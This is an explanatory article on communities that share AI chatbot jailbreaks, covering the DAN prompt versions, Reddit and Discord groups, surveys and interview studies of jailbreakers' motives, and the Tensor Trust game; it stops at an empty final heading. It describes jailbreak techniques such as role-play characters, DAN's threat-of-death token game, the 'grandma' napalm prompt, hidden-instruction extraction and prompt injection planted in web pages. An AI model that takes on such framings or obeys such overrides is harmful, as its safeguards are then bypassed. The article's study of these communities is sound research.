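# Online communities that share AI jailbreaks: who joins, why, and by what rules

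## What is an AI jailbreak, and how did people come to share them?

An AI jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. The model is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the input is usually ordinary prose that, for example, gives the chatbot a part to play or a story to continue. People started posting jailbreaks on Twitter (now X) and Reddit almost immediately after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within weeks some of them were working together. They tried out one another's prompts (the text a user gives a model), reworded the ones that had stopped working and posted the results. Communities like this have since gathered on Reddit, X, the group-chat service Discord and smaller websites.

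### Why chatbots refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet. That writing includes slurs, conspiracy theories and instructions for crimes, so after this first stage the model can produce those too. Developers then train it further. In a typical sequence described by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, people write sample answers for the model to imitate, people compare rival answers, and the developer rewards the model for output like the answers they preferred. One result is the refusal, in which the model declines a user's request. OpenAI also paid contractors in Kenya to label toxic text so that ChatGPT could learn to detect and avoid it, according to a Time investigation cited in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023).

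Safeguards are this training plus the filters and monitoring that a developer uses to keep a model from producing certain content. ChatGPT's early safeguards were broad. OpenAI wanted them to block stereotypes and controversial opinions as well as help with crimes. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT Into Breaking Its Own Content* includes an exchange in which the chatbot declined to tell a dirty joke.

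Jailbreaks are possible because the later training discourages some outputs without removing what the model learned earlier. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told Vice that safety measures added after the fact "are inherently limited". NIST sorts the jailbreaks that people write by hand into two types. The first brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. The second puts a request in a form that the model can understand but that its safety training never covered. Role play, the favourite method of the early communities, seems to belong mostly to the first type. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can patch it by changing something so that it stops working.

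### A word from phones

Hobbyists released a tool for bypassing Apple's restrictions on the first iPhone within days of the phone going on sale in 2007, and they came to call this "jailbreaking". *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of 28 people who were attacking language models in ChatGPT's first weeks, mentions changing the background image and installing pirated software as early uses of iPhone jailbreaks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worked on an iPhone jailbreak as a boy. "It's very strange to be on the other side of that," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in an interview that Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* quotes.

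As with phone jailbreaks, the maker releases an update, the jailbreak stops working, and users look for another. Otherwise the comparison is rather loose. A phone jailbreak alters the software on a device that somebody owns, whereas jailbreaking ChatGPT changes nothing in the model, which still runs on the company's computers. The user has to start again in the next conversation.

The bigger difference is the skill required. Breaking into a phone takes specialised knowledge, as does the older academic practice of changing an image so slightly that a classifier mislabels it. An attack on a chatbot can be written entirely in English. Inie and colleagues regard this as the first time in history that computer hacking has required no particular knowledge of computing. They point out that judging the result requires none either, since anyone who can read the reply can see whether the attack worked.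 They also describe a user study by Yu and others with 92 participants of varied backgrounds. Participants without training in computing or expertise in language models could jailbreak the models effectively, though people who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

### Prompt injection and red teaming

Many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", objected that the two are different. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection is an attack on an application built on top of a model. The application combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text that contains instructions of its own. For example, a stranger might hide a command on a web page, and an assistant reading the page for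 its user might obey it. A jailbreak targets the safety filters in the model itself and requires no third party.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are still used inconsistently. The Washington Post used "prompt injection" for a trick by Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who in February 2023 got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose its hidden instructions just by typing to it. *NIST*'s scheme classifies the jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for commands planted in outside material. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026), which is about unmasking suspected propaganda bots on social media, treats concealment from human readers as the defining feature of prompt injection. Willison's distinction is the most useful for understanding the communities because it depends on what the attacker is trying to defeat, and their members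 are mostly trying to defeat refusals.

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually so that someone can fix them. The term comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. Unlike professional red teamers, the hobbyists of late 2022 generally had no set goal and no one waiting for their findings. They also had no agreed name for what they were doing. When Inie and colleagues asked their interviewees for one, six said prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection and only two jailbreaking. Others suggested scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. The researchers chose "red teaming" because these people probed for limits, worked by hand, drew on one another's results and meant no harm. The evidence that they meant no harm is the interviewees' own word, and the researchers concede that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. Their definition also requires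 sharing for the benefit of model development and public knowledge, so it may not fit people who just want to make a chatbot swear.

Whether something counts as a jailbreak depends on what the model's maker meant to forbid, so the boundary can be unclear. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Willison (2026) collected the arguments as they came out. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the government's report, said that the model had refused to review faulty code for security problems but had complied when the testers asked for repairs, and that the testers had then turned its output into scripts for testing those repairs. She thought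 the model was working as intended. Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A universal jailbreak works on many models or for many kinds of forbidden request. If Anthropic meant to let the model repair code, it is hard to see what the testers bypassed, although the earlier refusal shows that the safeguards blocked at least part of the same work.

### The story of DAN

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", made jailbreaking famous. A Reddit user called walkerspider posted it in December 2022 on the subreddit r/ChatGPT. (A subreddit is a topic forum that volunteers moderate under Reddit's site-wide rules.) He was a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who gave reporters only the name Walker. His prompt asked ChatGPT to play a character exempt from its usual rules and to return to the role whenever it slipped. In character, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's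 murder and predicted the exact minute when AI would escape human control.

Walker told The Washington Post that he started testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as he heard about it from a friend. He was inspired by a Reddit forum where users were trading ways to make the chatbot play roles, such as a computer terminal or a catty teenager discussing Israel and the Palestinians. In Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023), he recalled r/ChatGPT as full of deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot. He wanted a neutral one that merely ignored the restrictions, some of which he thought blocked things unnecessarily. The prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing. The two accounts are broadly consistent, though he seems more curious about the limits in the first and more irritated by them in the second.

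Jailbreaks existed before DAN. People had been sharing screenshots of them since ChatGPT's release, and Walker openly built on what the forum already knew. He added a named character, in a prompt that anyone could copy whole. Within days some users found that ChatGPT was refusing again, even in character. Others changed the wording until the prompt worked and posted it under the next version number, as with software.

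| Version | Posted | Author | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 15 December 2022 | walkerspider | A character exempt from the rules |
| DAN 3.0 | 9 January 2023 | David Blunk | Fresh wording after earlier versions failed |
| DAN 5.0 | 4 February 2023 | SessionGloomy | A game with points and a threat |
| DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") | 7 February 2023 | Reddit users | Further rewrites, three days later |

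The first date comes from Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet jokes and crazes. The next two come from its *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, and the last comes from Vice.

DAN 5.0 was the version that went viral. It gave the character 35 tokens, which were points in a game, and took away four for every refusal. At zero, the character would die. Users had no power to switch ChatGPT off, but Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the threat could still work because a language model picks likely next words, and in human writing, giving in is a likely response to a death threat.

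It is harder to say how well DAN worked. SessionGloomy and many others posted successes, but people whose attempts fail have less reason to post. When Vice tried a DAN prompt, ChatGPT took on the role but refused to say the worst word in its vocabulary or reveal a government secret.

Two of the later authors described their reasons more lightly than Walker had. Blunk spoke to Getahun of a "fun side" to breaking rules, familiar to anyone in computer security. SessionGloomy called DAN 5.0 a fun task and was curious how popular his post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. He told Pero that he made a later version, DAN Heavy, because the field had gone quiet and he wanted to join the ranks of DAN creators. DAN 6.0's author gave Vice more serious motives, including exposing what he saw as ChatGPT's political bias and helping programmers to improve it. These accounts show that being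 a DAN creator had quickly become something people wanted, but they come from a handful of authors whose posts had already taken off and are little evidence about the people who only copied the prompts.

Users assumed that OpenAI was patching each version. According to Garbage Day, r/ChatGPT users had grown "increasingly paranoid" that company staff were watching the forum and closing each loophole as it rose to the top. The suspicion was reasonable, since OpenAI was updating ChatGPT weekly, and Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that the company was building its guardrails from users' queries. But OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, and it seldom discusses particular fixes. A prompt can also fail without any patch, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

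Vice called the exchange "something like an arms race", a phrase that stuck but may overstate what happened over the longer run. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined more than two million conversations from dedicated jailbreaking communities and general-purpose chatbots. Users' attacks did not become more complex over time, while the models' replies became less toxic. Toxicity is an imperfect measure here, because politely worded dangerous instructions may score low on it. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that each patch leads to a cleverer attack, and DAN's escalation in the winter of 2022–23 may have been unusual.

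### Where people gathered

At first, people shared jailbreaks across Twitter, Reddit and personal blogs, with no central place to find them. A few enthusiasts who collected them became public reference points for both developers and other users. Inie and colleagues found that by January 2023 people were also discussing jailbreaks in Slack and Discord groups.

r/ChatGPT, a general forum for users of the chatbot, was the first big meeting place. By February 2023 Garbage Day could describe it as "one big crowdsourced project" for getting ChatGPT to misbehave. Prompt websites appeared at about the same time, among them Jailbreak Chat, which Fortune (2023) profiled that April. Enthusiasts also set up subreddits wholly for jailbreaks, such as r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and Reddit later banned at least one of them.

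People shared jailbreaks on Discord servers, which are group-chat spaces with their own channels and moderators, from early on, and these servers later became more important. Of the jailbreaks collected by *PrompTrend* (2025), a system that gathers them from online communities, 42.9 per cent appeared first on Discord, though that share depends on which places the system monitored. *PrompTrend* attributes this to live conversation and light moderation. Privacy may also have helped, because a new jailbreak on an invitation-only server is harder for OpenAI to find than one at the top of a public page.

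## Who takes part, and how many are they?

The largest well-known group devoted to jailbreaks was the subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak. It had about 141,000 users in May 2025, according to *Dark LLMs* (2025), a paper on the dangers of models without safeguards. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. If both figures are right, the forum grew by more than 60 per cent in its last seven months.

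The Discord servers are much smaller. BASI, founded by a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, reportedly had over 20,000 members in 2026. A server run by David McCarthy, another jailbreaker, reportedly had almost 9,000 in April 2026. *Top 5 AI Jailbreaking Communities to Follow* (Sarig, 2024) lists two more Discord servers, BreakGPT and the Adversarial Alignment Lab, and a subreddit for DAN prompts, along with BASI and r/ChatGPTJailbreak, but doesn't give their sizes.

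Adding these numbers would not give the total number of participants, because one person can belong to several groups. After the Reddit ban, PiunikaWeb reported that displaced users were filling up Discord servers, so the 2026 Discord figures probably include some of the 229,000.

### Members and active members

*Dark LLMs* refers to all 141,000 users of r/ChatGPTJailbreak as "Jailbreakers", which overstates how many of them jailbreak models. Joining a subreddit takes one click, and people who lose interest have little reason to leave. Some members never post, and some join only to watch. Sarig's list appeared on the blog of Pillar Security, which sells protection against jailbreaks and whose researchers look for new techniques already in use. The member count includes any staff from such companies who join.

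The general forum r/ChatGPT had far more members than daily commenters. It had 2.8 million members when Sherwood News' *Subpar* described it as losing its spark, and its comments had peaked at 5,800 in a single day. Even if a different person had written each comment, that day's commenters would have equalled only about one in 480 of the membership.

Discord shows the number of people online next to a server's member count. In May 2026 its public directory showed 3,867 of 36,961 members (about 10 per cent) online on the server of the AI company Mistral, and 25,398 of 388,203 (about 7 per cent) on that of the search company Perplexity. Neither is a jailbreaking server, and the online count is a loose measure of participation. It includes people who have Discord open only to chat on another server, and it misses regulars who log in at a different time of day.

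Member counts can also understate a forum's audience. Anyone could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak and copy a prompt without joining, so it may have had more readers than members. It surely had far fewer authors than members, since a small number of accounts write many of the prompts.

### How many chatbot users try it?

The best evidence on people outside these groups is a British survey reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). In June and July 2024, the researchers used the online survey platform Prolific to screen 3,270 UK adults, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (35.7 per cent) used a chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of them completed the main questionnaire. The researchers then excluded people who failed a quality check, answered too quickly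 or turned out not to use chatbots, which left 906 people, of whom 840 used ChatGPT.

The questions never mentioned jailbreaking, because people may do it without knowing the word. The first question was whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to give an answer or do a task. Participants who said yes were then asked whether they had tried to make it produce something it had at first refused, and if so, why.

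Of the 834 people who answered the opening question, 483 had never met a refusal, 186 had met one and 165 had met several. 231 people had tried to get past a refusal, 114 of them once and 117 several times. They make up 25.5 per cent of the whole sample, or 28 per cent of those who answered, which is why the paper gives both "a fourth" and "over a quarter". Among the 351 people who remembered a refusal, about two in three had tried to get past it. Some of them had presumably asked for something forbidden on purpose, but many may have thought of trying only after they were refused.

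This definition of jailbreaking is very broad. It covers any attempt to overcome a chatbot's built-in limits, whether or not it worked, so somebody who reworded an innocent question once and gave up would count. One participant had been writing a book with a chatbot's help when the story reached a gory scene. Another was sure the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert doubt "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what they found, and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead.

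The survey did not ask whether anyone belonged to a community, but a rough calculation shows that most of these people cannot have belonged to a dedicated one. Weekly users are about 36 per cent of UK adults, so a quarter of them is 9 per cent of UK adults, or roughly five million people. Even if every member of r/ChatGPTJailbreak at the time of the ban had been British, they would have made up less than one in twenty of that number.

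### What the survey found about motives, gender and skill

Grosse and Ebert offered three motives, plus a space for others, and let people choose more than one.

| Motive | People | Share of all 906 users | Share of the 231 who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring capabilities or boundaries | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| Getting specific information | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

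The three motives were almost equally common. Sixty-five people named two of them and 38 named all three. The paper reports that 191 people named just one, but its totals add up only if that figure includes the 65 who named two, which would leave 126 with a single motive.

These results depend a good deal on which motives respondents could choose from. Grosse and Ebert originally planned to offer only two. They added exploring boundaries after volunteers testing the questionnaire suggested it, and it became the most popular answer. There was no box for objecting to censorship or wanting to improve the model, and only two people wrote in their own reason. "Specific information" is also a broad category that could include both a medical question and a request for help with a crime.

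Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (32 per cent compared with 16 per cent). Women made up 42.2 per cent of the sample but only 26 per cent of the jailbreakers (60 women and 168 men). Women chose entertainment least often and men chose information least often, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

People who rated themselves more skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried jailbreaking. The user study by Yu and others had a similar result. But both studies relied on self-ratings, and getting past a refusal could easily make someone feel skilled. The newest and longest-standing users jailbroke more than those in between, a pattern the paper doesn't explain. Age made no significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

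However, when Grosse and Ebert ran a regression, which tests each trait while holding the others constant, none of the traits predicted who would jailbreak. This is odd, given that the gender gap was two to one. They point out that some of the traits overlap, since people who were comfortable with technology in general were usually comfortable with chatbots too, and that this may have affected the analysis. The gap in the raw numbers is probably real, but the survey does not explain it. One possible explanation is that men run into more refusals because of how they use chatbots. In their free time, many more men than women in the sample used chatbots out of curiosity or for entertainment.

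All of this relies on people's memories of their own behaviour, reported in a questionnaire that took about four minutes. It also describes mid-2024, when fewer people used chatbots than do now.

### Amateurs and professionals

Most people the survey reached had run into a refusal while using a chatbot. Members of a Discord server for jailbreaks have sought out others who share the interest, but most of them do not seem to be professionals. McCarthy's server consists mainly of people who jailbreak as a hobby or alongside something else. Walker, who wrote the first DAN prompt, also fits this description.

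Some groups have closer links to professional security work. Kai Greshake, who founded the Adversarial Alignment Lab, is a security engineer and co-wrote the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. Sarig recommends Greshake's server for its technical discussions. It is hard to tell how the balance between amateurs and professionals has shifted, because Inie and colleagues interviewed too few people (28), and too early, to provide a baseline for groups with thousands of members.

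### The "Dan" boyfriends of Xiaohongshu

A very different group formed in China in the spring of 2024. Its members were mostly young women who wanted ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend. They gathered on Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app also known as Red or RedNote, where 88.8 per cent of active users in 2022 were women and 95.8 per cent were under 35, according to a market report cited by Xie (2024). Xie's study, *Open AI-Romance with ChatGPT, Ready for Your Cyborg Lover?*, is an online ethnography, which observes at length what the members of a group say and do online.

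On 31 March 2024 Lisa Li, a 30-year-old from Beijing who lived in California, posted a video of herself in her car talking aloud to DAN, a jailbreak she had come across on TikTok. She explained how to activate it, then asked what it would think if she had a crush on it. DAN swore and told her not to expect a dinner date. By the end of July the video had 152,000 likes and 9,209 comments. Many of the women who replied wanted to know how to make a Dan of their own (Zhang, 2024, *Dan's the man*, BBC).

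Xie found Li's followers exchanging prompts in the comments, particularly ones that made Dan swear or talk suggestively. They also helped each other get access to ChatGPT, which is not officially available in mainland China, a problem that English-speaking jailbreakers seldom face. A user there had to disguise her location, register a foreign account and, if she wanted to subscribe, find a payment method that OpenAI would accept. "If my account is blocked, just block it," one follower wrote. Dan mostly spoke English, and another follower regretted having slept through her English lessons.

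This was a jailbreak-sharing community, although it formed around a popular blogger rather than in a dedicated forum. As on r/ChatGPT, people adapted what they copied. A 29-year-old technology worker who called herself Jenna posted her own guide to training Dan within two weeks of Li's video, according to Sixth Tone's *How DAN, ChatGPT’s Rogue Twin, Is Wooing Young Chinese*. A 23-year-old student told Zhang that she had made hers a successful, gentle chief executive who respects women. *Girlhood Feminism as Soft Resistance* (2025) traces the character to the "dominant CEO" of Chinese romantic fiction, but describes the women's Dans as loyal and attentive, unlike real men, who might be aggressive or distant.

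The number of women who made a Dan is unclear. The hashtag for "Dan mode" had nearly 15 million views when Sixth Tone reported on it that spring and more than 40 million by 10 June, but one person can account for many views. Li's follower count is also a poor measure. She had 943,000 followers by June, but only about 230,000 had arrived since her first post about Dan, so roughly three-quarters had followed her for something else. According to Sixth Tone, many of her followers did not realise at first that the voice in the videos was a machine's.

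Zhang and Lu's *China's AI Boyfriends* describes a sizeable subculture of people with AI partners, again mostly young women. It has its own vocabulary, such as "cyber widow" for someone whose AI partner disappeared because the company withdrew the service. After Li gave interviews to CNN and the BBC, some users attacked her for exposing the subculture to the public. Several claimed that OpenAI had tightened its policies as a result and that their Dans' personalities had changed. Zhang and Lu leave open whether she was to blame. Users of r/ChatGPT had voiced much the same suspicion of OpenAI a year earlier. Not everyone in this subculture was a jailbreaker, since many found partners on Chinese apps designed for AI companionship.

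In November 2025, I2SC's *AI Girlfriend or AI Boyfriend?* (2025) still called Dan the most talked-about AI bachelor in China. Chinese women are not the only people who want such a partner. The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) profiled a woman who wrote in English under the name Ayrin and personalised ChatGPT to act out a sexual fantasy.

The Chinese case makes it risky to describe jailbreakers in general as male. Who takes part seems to depend heavily on what a jailbreak is for and where people come across it. Korean and Japanese forums may not resemble either Xiaohongshu or Reddit. For example, Discord's directory includes a Japanese server with 4,486 members, but it is about running language models on one's own computer. People who do that can choose a model with few safeguards, so they have less need for jailbreaks.

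### Age, country and income

There seem to be no reliable figures for the age, country or income of members of any of these groups. Reddit and Discord users go by invented names, and member counts don't include personal details.

The jailbreakers whose ages reporters have given are mostly young adults. Walker was 22, and the women in the Chinese coverage were between 23 and 30. But these are people who attracted a reporter's attention and agreed to talk, and reporters have good reason to avoid interviewing children. Grosse and Ebert surveyed only adults. *Dark LLMs* warns that jailbreaks are within easy reach of "even young kids and teenagers", but does not establish how many of them take part. OpenAI allowed people to use ChatGPT from the age of 13, so some members could have been teenagers.

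A community's language doesn't reliably show which countries its members live in, because an English-language subreddit can draw people from anywhere. Technical data might not help much either, since the women in China who reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, would have appeared to be somewhere else.

Income is the least documented of the three. Grosse and Ebert asked about education but not earnings. About 70 per cent of the weekly chatbot users they surveyed had a degree, and education did not predict who jailbroke. Xie notes that half the monthly users of the Chinese app Xiaohongshu lived in larger and richer cities, but that figure covers all users, including the many who never tried to create a Dan.

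## How far do curiosity and play explain it?

Early jailbreakers mostly said they were curious or having fun, and there is good reason to believe them. It is less clear whether the same motives explain the much larger communities that came later, because researchers have interviewed few of their members. The most detailed evidence comes from Inie and colleagues, who interviewed 28 people when jailbreaking was only weeks old.

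### Twenty-eight interviews

Inie and colleagues interviewed people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with those who were posting most about jailbreaks on Twitter, Slack and Discord, and asked each of them who else to interview. The recordings total 1,603 minutes, a little under an hour per person. The interviewers let people talk fairly freely and explained the aims of the study only at the end. They also asked participants to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud.

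The study uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers begin without a hypothesis and build their explanation from what people tell them. Analysis starts with the first interview and shapes the later ones. The researchers added the live demonstrations, for example, after the first interview, when they realised that a concrete example would make the conversation much more productive. They labelled more than 2,000 passages with 265 tags, such as "motivation; curiosity", then grouped the tags into 16 categories and worked out how the categories were connected. They stopped after interviewing 28 people because further interviews were adding little.

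One of the three analysts had been an interviewee. The other two invited him to join after they had annotated his interview, because they thought his knowledge would be valuable. This gave the team an insider's understanding but made it less independent of the people it was studying.

Grounded theory works well for identifying motives, but it is poorly suited to measuring how common they are. Inie and colleagues deliberately avoid most numbers, writing "most" for more than 14 people, "many" or "several" for 7 to 13, and "some" for 4 to 6. These terms still need careful reading, because they write in one passage that most participants did it simply for fun and in another that many named curiosity or play as a major motive, which is a smaller group on their own scale.

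Twenty-four of the 28 were men. Eight had doctorates, and two had gone no further than high school. The group included professors, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to check their security), employees of Microsoft and Google, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

Inie and colleagues suggest that they found so few women because women tend to report less interest in tinkering with technology. But they had approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview, so refusals account for some of the imbalance. The young Chinese women who rewrote DAN prompts to create an AI boyfriend were also tinkering with technology.

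### Limits, teamwork and alchemy

The researchers used the interviews to identify five traits that define the activity. People looked for a model's limits, meant no harm, worked by hand, relied on one another, and had what the paper calls an "alchemist mindset".

Jailbreaking is a search for limits, unlike the interviewees' ordinary use of chatbots, which included finding a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries. It is also done by hand, which excludes the automated attacks that computer scientists were already developing. The teamwork was informal. One man guessed that the whole scene was "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who took up each other's odd ideas much as improvising actors do. Even if he meant only his own circle, it was tiny compared with r/ChatGPTJailbreak three years later.

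The alchemist mindset means trying things without knowing why they work. One interviewee compared it to hacking "at something with a machete". Another liked to call prompts spells and models demons, and thought this kept him from believing his own hype about what the models could do. In Dolan's *LLM red teamers* (2025), Inie remarks that more senior interviewees were more likely to talk this way, so it was apparently not just a beginner's way of covering up ignorance.

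### Why they did it

Inie and colleagues distinguish motives from goals. They define a motive as the accumulated experience that makes someone want to do something, and a goal as a future result that the person can work towards and measure. The distinction is useful because one goal can serve several motives. A hobbyist who tries to get a chatbot to explain how to cook methamphetamine may be playing a game, while a professional tester with the same goal wants to find a fault and report it. According to the study, hobbyists are often satisfied if the model obeys, whereas professionals look for ways it fails.

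The researchers also distinguish intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, from extrinsic motivation, which is doing it for a reward or some other outside reason. Most of the interviewees were mainly intrinsically motivated and attacked models in their own time.

Curiosity often started with a small question about whether the model would do a particular thing. One man said he then fell into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" and lost an hour or two to something he had never meant to try. Most non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. For others the curiosity was more personal or philosophical. One wanted to know "how this affects me", and another had never in his career met anything in such an ethical grey area. A few people were making art and treated the model as a new medium.

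Fun was the most common motive. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one interviewee said. Much of the pleasure came from not knowing what the model would produce. One man wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Marvel character Drax. He never got it, so he asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their feelings. He found that far more entertaining. Some people made up games with a set goal, such as getting the model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead, and one of them set these challenges for his friends and family. Alex Albert, who created the website Jailbreak Chat, told Fortune that a successful jailbreak felt "like you just unlocked that next level" of a video game.

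Many interviewees were also worried about harm. One did not want Sam Altman or the public to think that OpenAI had powerful AI under control, and hoped to show that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Another argued that developers should not build certain applications while prompt injection has no fix. He had seen a website that wrote illustrated stories for children produce pictures of beheaded people after an attack. Several doubted that offensive language, which had received most of the press coverage, was the most serious problem. They brought up misinformation and automated hacking more often.

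Inie and colleagues count this concern as an intrinsic motive, which is hard to reconcile with their own definition. Someone who attacks a model to warn the public wants a result, however much they enjoy the work. The main finding would not change if concern were counted as extrinsic, since fun and curiosity would still come first. But "intrinsic" in this study covers campaigning as well as enjoyment.

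The extrinsic motives were professional and social. Some interviewees already worked on company red teams or researched AI security, and others hoped to. One said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this," and called that a banal answer. A researcher in language processing felt he had to understand the new models quickly to stay employable.

The social reward was attention. One person tweeted ChatGPT's rewrite of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and reckoned that 100,000 people had seen it. Many interviewees mentioned this kind of reward, but only after being asked directly about outside motives. Either it mattered less to them or they were less willing to volunteer it. An audience was part of the fun for one former improvisational comedian, who saw making something, publishing it and replying to responses as a single piece of play, "the whole cycle". SessionGloomy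 had a similar mix of reasons for writing DAN 5.0.

People named three kinds of goals: playing games, making content to share, and discovering risks. A single jailbreak could easily serve all three. This may be why the early scene stayed so cohesive, with professional red teamers borrowing their first tools from Twitter users who were only amusing themselves.

### Play on Reddit

Interviews depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. Two studies of Reddit looked at users' posts instead, and both found a great deal of play.

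*'Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again'* (Heuser and Vulpius, 2026) reports an online ethnography of r/ChatGPT and r/midjourney, a forum for users of the image generator Midjourney. The title refers to a well-known jailbreak that asked the chatbot to play a late grandmother who told bedtime stories about her job in a napalm factory. The study draws on domestication theory, which Roger Silverstone and Eric Hirsch set out in 1992. According to the theory, people tame a new technology by working out what it is for and fitting it into their daily lives, and they may give it uses that its makers never planned.

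Heuser and Vulpius identify jailbreaking, role-playing and playing "what if" as three ways early users tamed generative AI. They describe all three as "nontelic", meaning that they have no purpose beyond themselves, and argue that this kind of play drove a highly collaborative learning process. Users got to know the AI by making things with it, so the AI was both what they were taming and a means of taming it. This process also produced new genres of content.

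Grouping jailbreaking with role-play and "what if" games helps explain DAN, which joined the many characters users were already sharing on the forum. Many users at the time probably saw little difference between asking for a catty teenager and asking for a chatbot without rules.

It is harder to show from a forum that the play had no purpose, because people may have had a reason for writing posts that have no practical use. DAN 6.0's author, for instance, said he wanted to expose political bias, which nobody could have learned from the prompt alone. The study also covers early adopters in the first phase of the technology's public success. It was published in *Convergence* in February 2026, but it is not evidence about the jailbreakers of 2026.

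In *Interrogating AI*, Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2024) took a random sample of 372 from the 10,866 posts that had appeared on r/ChatGPT by 9 January 2023. In the sample, 201 posts (54 per cent) were about playing with the chatbot, 47 were about practical uses, and the other 124 covered matters such as technical faults and updates. The researchers then sorted the playful posts by what the user was trying to do, and could put one post under several headings.

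| Kind of play | Posts | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | 62 | Asked for ChatGPT's "opinions" on itself, humanity or OpenAI |
| Jesting | 49 | Asked for nonsense, such as a report on a World Cup on the moon |
| Imitating | 44 | Had it impersonate a person, an animal or an object |
| Challenging | 37 | Looked for mistakes, such as calling 27 a prime number |
| Tricking | 27 | Tried to get around its restrictions |
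| Contriving | 11 | Asked it to invent something, such as a new colour |

Tricking, the category closest to jailbreaking, accounts for about 7% of posts in the whole sample. So most people were playing in ways that broke no rules, even on the forum that made DAN famous and in the weeks when DAN first appeared. Fourteen of the 27 tricking posts asked the model more or less directly to drop its restrictions, often by using DAN. Some users who succeeded did nothing very harmful afterwards, such as one who asked DAN about its biggest pet peeve.

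These figures may make jailbreaking look more innocent than it was. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng chose Reddit partly because its users often post playful content, and they defined play as anything without a practical purpose outside the AI. They counted attempts to get around restrictions as play, whatever the user meant to do with the answer. They also replaced posts marked "not safe for work", a label for sexual and other explicit material, with the next post in the dataset, so people jailbreaking ChatGPT for erotica would have tended to drop out of the sample. The cut-off date skews the sample the same way, because the researchers stopped at an OpenAI update that restricted the chatbot further and, in their view, limited playful exploration.

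### Does learning together depend on play?

Users can learn from one another without breaking any rules. Balducci and Ugolini (2026), in *Prompt together*, observed two communities devoted to writing better prompts, r/PromptEngineering on Reddit and LearnAITogether on Discord. They found similar informal, collaborative learning there, although these members had come to improve their results. Play may well have drawn people to r/ChatGPT, but it does not seem necessary for the joint learning that Heuser and Vulpius observed.

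In the game Tensor Trust, each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tries to get into other players' accounts by sending text to their models. The attacks are prompt injections, but players write them in ordinary language, as jailbreakers do. Each player can read every attack on their own account and see whether it worked. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 to see which attacks the victims went on to use themselves.

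Within a week, players had reused 10 per cent of the attacks that had broken their own defences. Chen and colleagues found that players used only 0.03 per cent of similar attacks that were circulating at the same time but had never reached them. If the model began its reply with "access granted" but then went on, the game counted the attack as a failure, and players copied it about as rarely as any other failure. Most of the copying came from people who were already attacking others, so being robbed turned few peaceful players into attackers.

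The Tensor Trust players were learning in order to win. They could also have been having fun, as chess players do, because play can be the motive even when the goal is precise. Calling jailbreaking "nontelic" (without a goal) confuses motive with goal. But Tensor Trust gave out virtual money for successful attacks and showed every victim a working copy of the attack, so players had more reason to copy what worked than they would on a forum, where the only reward is other people's approval.

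### Jailbreaks as stories

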